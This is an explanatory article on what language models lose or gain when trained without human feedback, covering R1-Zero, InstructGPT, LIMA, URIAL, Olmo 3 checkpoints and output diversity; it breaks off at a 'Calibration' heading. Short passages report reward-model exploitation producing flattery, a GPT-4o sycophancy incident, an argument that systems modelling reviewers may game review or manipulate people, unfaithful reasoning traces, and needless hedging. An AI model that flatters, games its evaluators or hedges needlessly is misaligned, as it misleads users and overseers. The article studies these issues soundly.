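# Capability and usability costs of language models trained without human feedback

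## Base models, human feedback and rewards that a program can check

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given the text before it. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their developers have trained further. For most of them, this training includes human feedback. People judge the model's outputs, and training makes the model more likely to produce outputs like the ones they judged better.

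A developer can skip training on human feedback by using the model as it stands once it has learned to predict text. Another way is to train it further only on problems whose answers a program can check, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1-Zero, released in January 2025. Both kinds of model can be very capable but awkward to use. They may keep writing after the answer, ignore a requested format or reason in a mixture of languages. It is hard to tell how much of this comes from the missing human feedback, because chat models are built with several kinds of human input and most comparisons change more than one of them at once.

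### From text prediction to a chat model

Training starts with pretraining, which produces a base model. The developer has the model predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a very large body of text, and adjusts the model's parameters so that the true next token becomes more probable. Nobody has to label the text because it already contains the correct answers, as Barolo (2026) explains in *From Tokens to Agents*. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3-Base, from which it made R1-Zero, on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

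Supervised fine-tuning keeps the same training rule but teaches the model to predict good answers to requests, using text with special markers that show where the user's words end and the assistant's begin. InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, used roughly 13,000 examples written by people. Tülu 3, an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI, used about a million, most of them written by other language models (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

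Preference training comes next. In the version that OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) made standard, hired labelers rank several outputs for the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict which output the labelers would prefer, and reinforcement learning adjusts the chat model so that its outputs score well. A later method, Direct Preference Optimization, skips the reward model and trains directly on the ranked pairs. Often another language model judges the outputs in place of the labelers. This is still preference training, but human judgment then enters indirectly, through the principles that people wrote for the judging model or through that model's own training.

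The newest stage replaces the judge with a program. The reward is 1 if the model's final number matches the answer key, or if its code passes the tests, and otherwise 0. This is a verifiable reward. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, write the goal of both kinds of reinforcement learning in one form. Training maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β · log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

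where x is the prompt, y the model's response, π the probability that the current model gives to that response, and π_ref the probability that a reference copy gives to it. The second term penalises drift away from the reference copy, and β sets how heavily. In preference training r is a reward model's score. With a verifiable reward it is the program's verdict.

Tülu 3 went through all of these stages in this order. R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to verifiable rewards, which is what "R1-Zero-style training" means. Recipes have since become more varied. Lambert describes several 2026 models whose developers trained separate specialist models and then trained a single student model to match all of them. Such a student can learn preferences from its teachers without being trained on any preference labels.

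Lambert shows what the later stages change by giving two models the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, immediately names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, John McCain's Senate seat, an executive order on faith-based organisations, plant breeders' rights, and the fact that 2009 began on a Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute built on that base model, names Bush, adds the dates of his two terms and stops.

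Both models produced the right name, so this is hardly a difference in knowledge. The base model kept generating text after the name because it was continuing a web page, where more text would follow. For the same reason, a base model given the question "What is the capital of France?" may continue with the same question about Germany and Italy.

But only part of the improvement comes from human feedback. Lambert attributes the question-and-answer format to supervised fine-tuning, and the warmth and reliability of the answers to preference training. A comparison between a base model and a finished chat model measures the combined effect of the two stages.

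### Where people enter the training

Guo and colleagues document R1-Zero closely enough to go through the human inputs one at a time.

| Human input | What people contribute | Used for R1-Zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Web pages, books and code, written for other purposes | Yes |
| Example answers | Answers for the model to imitate | No |
| Preference labels | Judgments of which output is better | No |
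| Problems and answer keys | Exam and contest questions, reference answers, software tests | Yes |
| Prompt template | A short text that frames every problem | Yes |

R1-Zero's training prompts placed each problem inside a short template describing a conversation between a user and an assistant. In the template, the assistant first thinks and then answers, with separate tags around the two parts. A format reward enforced the tags. So even R1-Zero's training presented every problem through a person's idea of what an assistant does.

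Rewards based on answer keys also depend on human choices about which problems to include. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning used about 26,000 mathematics problems, ranging from school exams to international olympiads. Guo and colleagues left out proofs because they found it too difficult to determine whether a proof was correct.

Pretraining text matters most. It is full of advice, explanation, persuasion, worked solutions and complaints about bad answers, and a model that predicts it well has learned a good deal about the people who wrote it. Skipping preference training does not undo that. Human feedback may also have influenced R1-Zero through its pretraining text. OpenAI had trained its chat models on human preferences, and Guo and colleagues report that some of the web pages in their pretraining data held many answers generated by OpenAI's models. They say that they did not include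 such material on purpose, but that their base model may have learned from those models indirectly.

Preference labels come from particular people. OpenAI said that InstructGPT was shaped by the views of its labelers, the researchers who instructed them, and the customers who supplied the prompts, as well as by the company's usage policies. Labelers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT's outputs at about the same rate as those who had, but OpenAI did not claim that the model reflected the preferences of any broader group. A model trained without this stage loses the judgments of a group of labelers working under one company's guidelines.

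### Reasons for leaving human feedback out

The most obvious reason to train without human feedback is cost. Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, a single human preference label costs a dollar or more, and sometimes over ten dollars per prompt. A smaller contract with a labeling firm costs about $500,000. Once an answer key exists, a program can grade any number of attempts for the cost of computing time. DeepSeek had R1-Zero attempt each question 16 times per training step.

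A language model's judgment costs less than a cent, so price alone is a reason to keep preference training but replace the human labelers with a model. The model's labels are consistent, but they have systematic biases that pass to any model trained on them. As a rule of thumb, Lambert considers human labels noisy but not very biased.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without human examples mainly because Guo and colleagues suspected that such examples limit what a model can learn, since people who write out solutions tend to omit the checking and second thoughts that got them there. This concern is about example answers and has little to do with preference labels, which R1-Zero also did without. R1-Zero's large gains in mathematics show that a strong base model can learn to reason without examples of reasoning, but not that good examples would have held it back.

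Reinforcement learning can also exploit errors in a learned reward model, because it favours any output that scores well and the reward model only estimates what people like. Lambert reproduces an experiment in which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic split a set of preference data in half, trained one reward model on each half, and optimised a chat model against the first. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second.

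The result can be flattery, or long, confident answers that help no more than short ones. In April 2025 an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o led the model to praise a user who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet. Guo and colleagues say they used no reward models on reasoning tasks because language models can exploit them and retraining them is expensive. A program that compares two numbers is much harder to fool, but it cannot judge an essay. Guo and colleagues concede that a dependable reward for writing is difficult to construct.

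The remaining reason comes from AI safety and is older than any of these models. Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, urge caution about building advanced AI around "human models", meaning learned representations of what people want, approve of or do. Suppose an AI system designs a city's transit network and the plans look excellent to the engineers who review them. If the system knows about transport and nothing about reviewers, a plan that looks good is probably good. If the system has also learned what reviewers approve of, the plan may merely be suited to passing review, and the engineers can no longer tell from their review whether it is good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past tests instead of the subject.

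They add that mistakes become more dangerous. A program error that reverses the sign of a goal does more harm when the goal concerns human welfare than when it concerns puzzles, and an accurate model of human psychology is most of what a system needs to manipulate people. They do not consider their arguments decisive, and they acknowledge that it is unclear how to make good use of a system that knows nothing about people and that even abstract puzzles carry some information about their designers.

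This gives R1-Zero-style training less support than it might seem to. Kumar and Garrabrant remark that training on human text makes human models much more likely than training in a computer-generated world does, and R1-Zero starts from trillions of tokens of text. They also think that a developer should either model people very well or not do it at all, and a base model does neither. Still, an answer key doesn't reward a model for pleasing readers, so a reader who finds R1-Zero's solution convincing has somewhat better grounds for believing it than if the model had trained on readers' approval. But a strict ban on human models would also harm safety by preventing people from supervising how a system reasons, because that supervision brings their judgments into training and the system learns about them in the process.

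### Three things that "readable" can mean

Reasoning models such as R1-Zero write a long reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before they answer. Complaints about the readability of these models mix up three separate issues.

The first is whether the final answer is clear to the person who asked. R1-Zero did badly here because it gave only the result after its trace, with no explanation. When Guo and colleagues prepared training data for its successor, R1, they had to use another model to turn R1-Zero's traces into presentable solutions.

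A model can write a clear answer after a chaotic trace. A user may never look at the trace, but a developer who wants to find an error or monitor the model has to. Training can also reward the two differently. In R1's training, the reward model for helpfulness scored only the final summary, not the trace. Legibility, the usual term for how well a reader can follow a text, therefore needs to be stated separately for answers and traces.

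A readable trace is not necessarily faithful, the term researchers often use for a trace that reflects the model's actual reasoning. A lucid trace may give a plausible account that differs from the computation behind the result, while a garbled one in two languages may contain every step. Training for legibility can widen this gap between readability and faithfulness. In R1's case, human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's traces in a natural, conversational style, and a language model rewrote more in the same manner. R1 learned from these to say "I" where R1-Zero had tended to say "we" or to avoid the first person. Guo and colleagues warn that such vivid traces may gain unwarranted trust, since the style reflects DeepSeek's engineering and is no sign of human-like intelligence.

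### The benchmarks

Much of the evidence on these models rests on four tests:

- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, measures skill at contest mathematics. The model must produce a number, and a program compares it with the official answer.
- IFEval measures instruction following. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, wrote about 500 prompts with 25 types of constraint, such as a minimum word count or a required keyword, which programs can check, as *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) notes.
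- AlpacaEval measures how often a judge, itself a language model, picks the tested model's answer to a general request over a reference model's answer. Version 2.0 corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.
- Arena-Hard makes the same kind of comparison on harder requests from users, again with a language model as judge. DeepSeek used a version of GPT-4.

None of these tests relies on a person for scoring or grades the reasoning trace. AIME and IFEval are objective but narrow. For example, a dull or false essay passes IFEval if it has enough words. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard come closer to what preference training aims at. But Guo and colleagues used Arena-Hard's judging prompt, with their own DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, to produce the 66,000 preference pairs behind R1's helpfulness reward, so a high Arena-Hard score for R1 partly reflects training toward a similar target.

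## Ratings of base models and their tuned versions

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the experiment that made preference training standard, in which OpenAI turned its base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the models' outputs. They then judged the finished models on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training, and preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

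The ratings don't show that the small model had more knowledge. Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, and it wrote three more story assignments. When they asked about the purpose of a list in some computer code, it produced four multiple-choice options, although it answered the question on about half of its other attempts. A rater who saw the multiple-choice options would mark the model down for format, which is fair from a customer's point of view but is little evidence of what the model can do.

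### What each stage added to InstructGPT

Comparisons between models of the same size are more informative. Ouyang and colleagues compared four versions of the 175-billion-parameter model: plain GPT-3, GPT-3 prompted to follow instructions, GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning on the example answers, and InstructGPT, which also had preference training. Ratings rose in that order. In direct comparisons, the labelers preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, to prompted GPT-3 71%, and to the fine-tuned model about 73%.

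So preference training added a good deal to what the example answers had already achieved. How much the example answers themselves helped is less clear from these figures. InstructGPT did not beat the prompted model by a clearly wider margin than it beat the fine-tuned one, as it should have if the example answers had helped much more than the prompt. Two of the researchers had found the prompt in a contest, each spending an hour trying out candidates. Their prompt may have provided much of the benefit of 13,000 example answers, although the fine-tuned model ranked higher overall.

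The content of the examples mattered more than their number. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two collections of academic language tasks, using about a million examples from each. These models won fewer than 30% of comparisons with the model fine-tuned on the contractors' answers. Academic collections lean toward classification and short factual questions, which made up about 18% of requests from OpenAI's customers, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

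The labelers also marked specific faults, which are easier to interpret than an overall preference. On tasks such as summarising, where the output should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made something up 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%. InstructGPT also followed explicit constraints, such as a two-paragraph limit, more often than GPT-3.

The ratings have weaknesses. Labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and they had to guess what the customer who wrote a prompt had wanted. Many test prompts came from people already using InstructGPT models, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results hardly changed on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues also suspect that InstructGPT learned to hedge because they had told labelers to reward humility. For example, when asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high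 speed, it answered that nobody could accurately predict the outcome.

### The alignment tax

Preference training made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), sentence completion (HellaSwag), and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues call this kind of loss an alignment tax, and worry that a high tax would give developers a reason to prefer models without preference training.

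Their remedy was to keep training the model on some of its original text during reinforcement learning. This adds a term to the training goal given earlier:

γ · log π(z), averaged over passages z of pretraining text

where γ sets how much the old text counts. The change reduced the losses on all the tests without making the labelers like the outputs less. On HellaSwag the model even overtook GPT-3, though it still lagged on DROP, SQuAD and translation. Raising β, which holds the model closer to its starting point, worked less well. It cost much of the reward, and the DROP and SQuAD scores never fully recovered.

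Supervised fine-tuning can cause a similar loss of capability without any preference training. In *RLSR*, Wang, Wong and Belkin (2025) fine-tuned three open base models on 100,000 example answers from the Tülu collection. They also used the same examples for reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and is rewarded for coming close in meaning to the example. The table gives scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and on HumanEval, a programming test.

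| Base model and test | Base | Supervised fine-tuning | Reward for similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-Pro | 33.0 | 23.1 | 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU-Pro | 44.0 | 41.6 | 44.1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, MMLU-Pro | 58.1 | 55.4 | 58.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HumanEval | 37.2 | 44.5 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, HumanEval | 56.7 | 65.2 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, HumanEval | 48.2 | 65.2 | 59.2 |

Fine-tuning lowered the exam scores of all three models and raised their programming scores. After reinforcement learning with the reward for similarity, the models kept their exam scores and most of the programming gain. Both methods used the same examples, so the loss came from the way the models learned from them. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, may explain part of the loss, because Wang and colleagues set it ten to thirty times higher for fine-tuning than for reinforcement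 learning.

Tuning can also reduce performance outside exams. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025) compares six open base models with their chat versions on a measure of specialist knowledge that avoids multiple-choice questions. The base models generally did better, and the drop after tuning was clearest in Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B v0.3. Separately, tuning can reduce the variety of a model's outputs and worsen its calibration.

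### A thousand example answers

InstructGPT's gains raised the question of whether tuning teaches a model anything new. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which is that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and tuning teaches it which format to use with people. If so, a small number of good examples should be enough to tune a model.

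The researchers fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta on exactly 1,000 examples, with no preference training. Most of the examples came from question-and-answer forums, the how-to site wikiHow and a forum for short fiction. The researchers wrote 200 answers themselves in a uniform, helpful tone and took another 50 examples, some lightly edited, from a collection of language tasks.

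Crowd workers then compared the model, LIMA, with five others on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer equal or better in 65% of comparisons with DaVinci003 (an OpenAI model with preference training), 58% with Google's Bard, and 43% with GPT-4. These figures include ties, so crowd workers preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57% of comparisons. Ratings by GPT-4 largely followed the same pattern and matched those of crowd workers 78% of the time, while crowd workers agreed with one another 82% of the time.

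LIMA showed that a thousand examples can produce a pleasant assistant. It is weaker evidence about preference training, because LIMA and the preference-trained models it was compared with had different base models. A strong base model with light tuning may beat a weaker one with heavy tuning, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the tuning from that of the base model. The five comparison models also didn't include LIMA's untuned base model, so the study doesn't measure how much the thousand examples added.

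LIMA ("Less Is More for Alignment") also relied on human judgment, because careful selection of its training examples partly served the purpose that preference labels serve elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues took only Stack Exchange answers that forum users had voted to the top, with a score of at least 10. In a side experiment on a smaller model, dropping the quality and style filters lowered the average helpfulness score by half a point on a six-point scale. A 16-fold increase in the number of examples made no difference.

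LIMA was weak at conversation. All 1,000 of its training examples consisted of one request and one answer, and in 6 of 10 live conversations it stopped following the prompt within three exchanges. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 dialogues and retrained the model, failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46, and the share of excellent answers rose from 45% to 76%. They take this as support for their hypothesis, since 30 examples can hardly teach a new ability. The test was small, though, and they graded it themselves.

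### Three examples in the prompt

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) went further in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* and left the base model's parameters unchanged. They first examined which words tuning changes. They had Llama 2 7B Chat answer 1,000 requests. At each position in an answer, they gave the base model the request and the answer so far, and looked up how highly it ranked the token the chat model had chosen.

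The base model ranked the tuned model's token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. Across three pairs of models, only 5 to 8% of the tuned model's tokens fell outside the base model's top three. Many of these were stylistic or cautionary words, such as "However", "Thank", "sorry" and "cannot", and they were most common near the start of an answer. Names, facts and figures were mostly the same in both models.

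This is good evidence that the facts in these answers came from pretraining, but weak evidence that the base model could have written the answers unaided, because at every position it was continuing text by the chat model. When the chat model has begun an answer with "Thank you for asking! The", it has already done the hard part of acting as an assistant. The count also treats all tokens alike, but 8% of a 200-token answer is 16 tokens, and a single "cannot" can turn an answer into a refusal.

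Lin and colleagues then built URIAL, a prompt of about 1,000 tokens containing some general rules and three example exchanges. GPT-4 scored the answers to 800 ordinary requests from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT scored the answers to 200 harmful requests on safety. The base model Llama 2 70B averaged 3.33 with a bare template and 4.74 with URIAL, slightly above the 4.67 of Meta's chat version, which had gone through both supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Mistral 7B also scored higher with URIAL (4.63) than its official tuned version did (4.44). The weaker Llama 2 7B scored slightly lower with URIAL than its chat version did.

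Length doesn't explain the result for the 70-billion-parameter model, whose URIAL answers averaged 171 words against 258 for the chat version. Style explains a lot, since Llama 2 7B scored 3.32 for helpfulness when the examples in the prompt had plain, short answers, and 4.22 with URIAL. Lin and colleagues had modelled URIAL's example answers on ChatGPT's friendly opening, numbered list and closing summary, a style they trace to human feedback. With URIAL, a base model can copy the style that preference training produces, but someone first had to discover that people like it.

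Scores were also close to the top of the scale. GPT-4 rated the latest GPT-4's answers only 0.06 points higher on average than those of Llama 2 70B with URIAL, which suggests that the test was poor at distinguishing between good assistants. Human annotators agreed with the GPT judges in 87.8% of pairwise comparisons.

### Whether prompting closes the gap

A harder test, MT-Bench, gave different results. In MT-Bench, a model answers a question and then a follow-up, and GPT-4 grades each answer from 1 to 10. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) compared nine base models using URIAL with their official tuned versions on this test. The table shows five of the pairs.

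| Base model | Question: URIAL | Question: tuned | Follow-up: URIAL | Follow-up: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL scored higher than the tuned version on the opening question only for Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B v0.1, both of which Lin and colleagues had used in their study. Averaged over all nine pairs, the tuned versions scored about 0.8 points higher on the opening question and 2.0 points higher on the follow-up. The GPT-4 row may be biased because GPT-4 was grading itself, but the Llama 3 rows show the same pattern.

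Some of the follow-up gap comes from URIAL's prompt, which contains only single exchanges. When Zhao and colleagues extended its three examples to two exchanges each, the follow-up score of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 5.31 to 6.44. Different examples, also with two exchanges each, raised it to 6.71, about one point below the tuned version's 7.73.

Part of URIAL's success came from its decoding settings rather than its examples. Lin and colleagues had the models always pick the most probable next token, with a penalty for repetition. With these settings, Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on the opening question without any examples and 7.00 with URIAL. More random sampling made the base model much worse but barely affected the tuned one. Tuning therefore also makes a model more reliable under ordinary settings, a benefit that a test at a single favourable setting doesn't show.

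Zhao and colleagues then compared putting examples in the prompt with using the same examples for supervised fine-tuning. With up to 50 examples, the two methods scored about the same on the opening question on Mistral 7B v0.2. Fine-tuning kept improving with more examples, and with 4,000 it almost matched the official tuned version. It also improved the follow-up answers, even though each example was a single exchange, whereas adding more examples to the prompt made them worse. Since this fine-tuning used no preference labels, example answers alone can produce most of the abilities MT-Bench measures, at least for this model.

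MT-Bench doesn't show exactly how much the conversation itself contributes to a low follow-up score, because the follow-up is a different question and may be harder. *TurnWise* (2026) tests a model twice on the same AlpacaEval request, once alone and once after several earlier turns on related questions, so that a drop in the score reflects the conversation.

Some evidence also suggests that tuning adds more than form. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compares Llama 3 8B fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,000 general examples with the same model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of a specific task, either school mathematics or multi-step questions. The task-specific examples led to far better results on their task. They may have drawn out an ability the model already had, but if so, LIMA's examples had failed to draw it out. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in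 Alignment* (2025) argues that success with a few examples proves that light methods can achieve some of what full tuning does, but doesn't establish how much of full tuning is superficial.

### Checkpoints from open models

A few developers release intermediate versions, or checkpoints, as well as the base model and the finished chat model, so readers can compare the model before and after each training stage. The most complete example is Olmo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that their reasoning model improved at each of three stages: supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards.

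*Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which repeats the first two stages of the Olmo 3 recipe on other models, reports that these stages use 2.1 million example answers and 150,000 preference pairs. More than 130,000 of the examples and over 40,000 of the pairs train precise instruction following, so a high IFEval score for a model trained this way partly reflects practice at that kind of task.

Tuning makes Olmo 3's answers much shorter. In *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter base model averaged 433 tokens per response, and the tuned version averaged 31 on the same prompts. Anyone who compares such outputs is largely judging whether the model stopped writing.

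Factual accuracy is a better guide to substance. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) checks whether evidence supports the claims in long answers from the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct after each stage of training. Preference training increased the number of supported claims, though the model also declined to answer more often. Training with verifiable rewards then raised the share of claims that were supported. But when the example answers kept to what the base model already knew, supervised fine-tuning alone achieved a higher share than all three checkpoints, with about as many supported claims.

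The largest gain from preference training in these comparisons is in mathematics, where one might least expect it. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on another open model, gives these scores:

| Checkpoint | MMLU-Pro | MMLU-Redux | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 50.4 | 66.8 | 47 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 50.7 | 73.2 | 53 |
| After preference training | 57.3 | 75.5 | 70 |

AIME has 30 problems a year, so the six-point gain from fine-tuning amounts to about two problems. The 17-point gain from preference training is harder to dismiss, and it is the opposite of an alignment tax. The model probably learned how to solve problems from preference pairs that contrast good reasoning with bad, since better taste in prose would not produce this gain. Ettinger and colleagues chose their pairs with this contrast in mind, and say that preference training improved Olmo 3's reasoning beyond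 what fine-tuning alone could achieve.

Base models have changed as well. Before any tuning, many developers now add a stage called midtraining, in which the model continues to predict text, but from a smaller and more carefully chosen collection. For Olmo 3, that collection deliberately included instructions and reasoning traces. *How2Everything* (2026) tested how well models write step-by-step procedures. OLMo 2 1B, a very small model from the same institute, scored 1.59 at the end of ordinary pretraining, 6.39 after midtraining and 5.96 after all its tuning. These scores are low, but all of the improvement came before tuning, which would normally get the credit. A recent base model may already have been trained on thousands of worked answers, in which case a comparison that starts from it will understate what such answers contribute.

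A gain from preference training also doesn't have to come from human feedback. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2026) applies preference training directly to base models, without supervised fine-tuning first, which should isolate its effect. However, five chat models wrote the candidate answers and a reward model ranked them. The experiment can show how well a base model learns a ranking, but the ranking is the reward model's estimate of what people would like.

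## Tasks on which base models beat their tuned versions

Base models often do better than their tuned versions on tasks that need a spread of answers, whereas most of the tests described so far require one good answer. For example, a rock-paper-scissors player has to be unpredictable, a novelist may want twenty different openings, and events that a forecaster calls 70% likely should happen about 70% of the time.

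*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) makes the most direct comparison. It compares each of the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base models with Meta's tuned version, Llama-Instruct, and with three checkpoints of Tülu 3, taken after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training, and after the final reinforcement learning.

### Random numbers and guessing games

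The simplest task was to name a random whole number from 0 to 10. West and Potts collected 1,500 valid answers from each model. The base models' answers were spread fairly evenly. The tuned versions strongly favoured 7, as people do, and their answers were roughly ten times further from an even spread on a standard statistical measure. The base models also chose 7 most often, so tuning probably amplified a bias they had learned from human text.

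Raising the temperature, which flattens a model's probabilities for the next token, did not fix this. West and Potts raised it until the smaller tuned models were at least as uncertain about the next token as the base model, but the numbers these tuned models produced were still less evenly distributed. Much of the extra probability went to tokens that weren't valid answers.

When the models had to write ten random numbers in a row, the tuned models spread their choices more evenly than the base models, but they did so by avoiding repeats. A random sequence of this kind most often contains three repeats. The base models' sequences also most often contained three, while the tuned models' most often contained none.

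West and Potts then had the models play rock-paper-scissors and a version of hide-and-seek. The opponent was a program that read the model's probabilities for its next move and always played the best reply to the most likely move. The table shows wins minus losses, in percentage points.

| Player | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
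| Perfectly random | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tülu 3, fine-tuning only | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tülu 3, after preference training | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu 3, finished | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

The base models did best throughout, though their choices were far from random. Preference training caused most of the drop in performance in rock-paper-scissors. In hide-and-seek, supervised fine-tuning had already caused more than half of the drop. A human opponent can't see a model's probabilities, so the scores exaggerate how badly a tuned model would do against a person. West and Potts point out that a model that is hard to predict in a competitive setting could be a safety concern.

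The effect can be extreme. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o for a random number from 1 to 100, and it answered 42 in 78% of 200 attempts. When they ruled out 42, it chose 37 about half the time. When they told it to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%, it answered A every time, although it gave the correct probabilities when asked for them. To match some of the target distributions, the model would need a temperature near 17, but the interface allows at most 2.

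### Poems

For the creative task, West and Potts had the 70-billion-parameter models write four-line poems about everyday topics. For each of four topics, crowd workers compared pairs from a pool of 15 poems, five each from the base model, Llama-Instruct and the finished Tülu 3. They judged originality, pleasantness and overall preference in separate contests.

A poem by the base model won for originality on all four topics but never for pleasantness. Tülu 3 won two of the preference contests, and Llama-Instruct and the base model won one each. Preference correlated somewhat with pleasantness (a rank correlation of 0.34) and hardly at all with originality (−0.08). Training on crowd workers' preferences would therefore reward pleasantness but give little reward for originality.

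The difference is clear in the poems about sleep, where all five of Llama-Instruct's begin with the word "Softly". But the base model's winner for originality on that topic is an old-fashioned lament that addresses sleep using "thy", so the workers were probably judging originality against the other 14 poems, not against poetry in general. With only 60 poems and four winners per quality, the result is suggestive at best.

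### Fine-tuning or preference training

Researchers have measured variety on ordinary tasks more extensively. An early example, *Creativity Has Left the Chat* (Mohammadi, 2024), compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version. The chat version generated less varied customer profiles for a marketing exercise, and its accounts of the computer scientist Grace Hopper fell into a few tight clusters. When Mohammadi made the chat version depart from its usual wording, it returned to that wording.

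That comparison can't separate the stages of tuning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) separates them for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. The researchers collected 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

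| Version of Olmo 3 | Fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (R1-Zero-style training) | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Supervised fine-tuning did more damage than preference training in both of the fully tuned versions. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the example answers. Two models generated all of Think's example answers, while Instruct's came from a broader set of sources. The two versions aren't independent, however, because Instruct's fine-tuning started from Think's fine-tuned checkpoint.

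In other experiments, preference training accounted for more of the lost variety. The same three researchers, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), trained Llama 3.1 8B to summarise texts in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*. On a scale where 0 means that all summaries of a text have the same meaning, variety was 0.46 after fine-tuning on summaries written by people and 0.24 after preference training on human judgments. When the preferred answers were a larger model's summaries, variety fell to 0.07 or 0.08 with methods that train on fixed examples, and was 0.22 to 0.25 with reinforcement learning. Preference training without human feedback can therefore reduce variety more than preference training with it.

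*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites similar work by Liu, in which fine-tuning preserved variety but preference training reduced it. After preference training, all answers to the same question had the same meaning for 40 to 79% of the questions in one test.

Jang and colleagues found that fine-tuning and preference training both made models worse at choosing randomly. They measured how far a model's choices were from a target distribution, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1. The error of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, rose from 0.24 to 0.32 after fine-tuning, to 0.41 after preference training and to 0.44 after training with verifiable rewards. Mistral 7B v0.3's error rose from 0.20 to 0.45 in its official tuned version, which was trained without human feedback according to public descriptions. Further pretraining, mostly on code, did not increase Qwen2.5 7B's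 error, so additional training alone doesn't explain the loss.

Skipping preference training is not enough to preserve variety in a model's answers. A developer would also have to skip fine-tuning on example answers, or choose the examples well. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models' answers are too varied for a task before fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning can bring variety closer to the right amount whether a model starts with too much or too little.

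Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, since a model that makes fewer mistakes also gives fewer different answers. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the loss remained when they compared only correct answers from the Olmo 3 models. Less than 10% remained on the programming test HumanEval, around 60% on mathematics, and 83% on IFEval.

### Calibration

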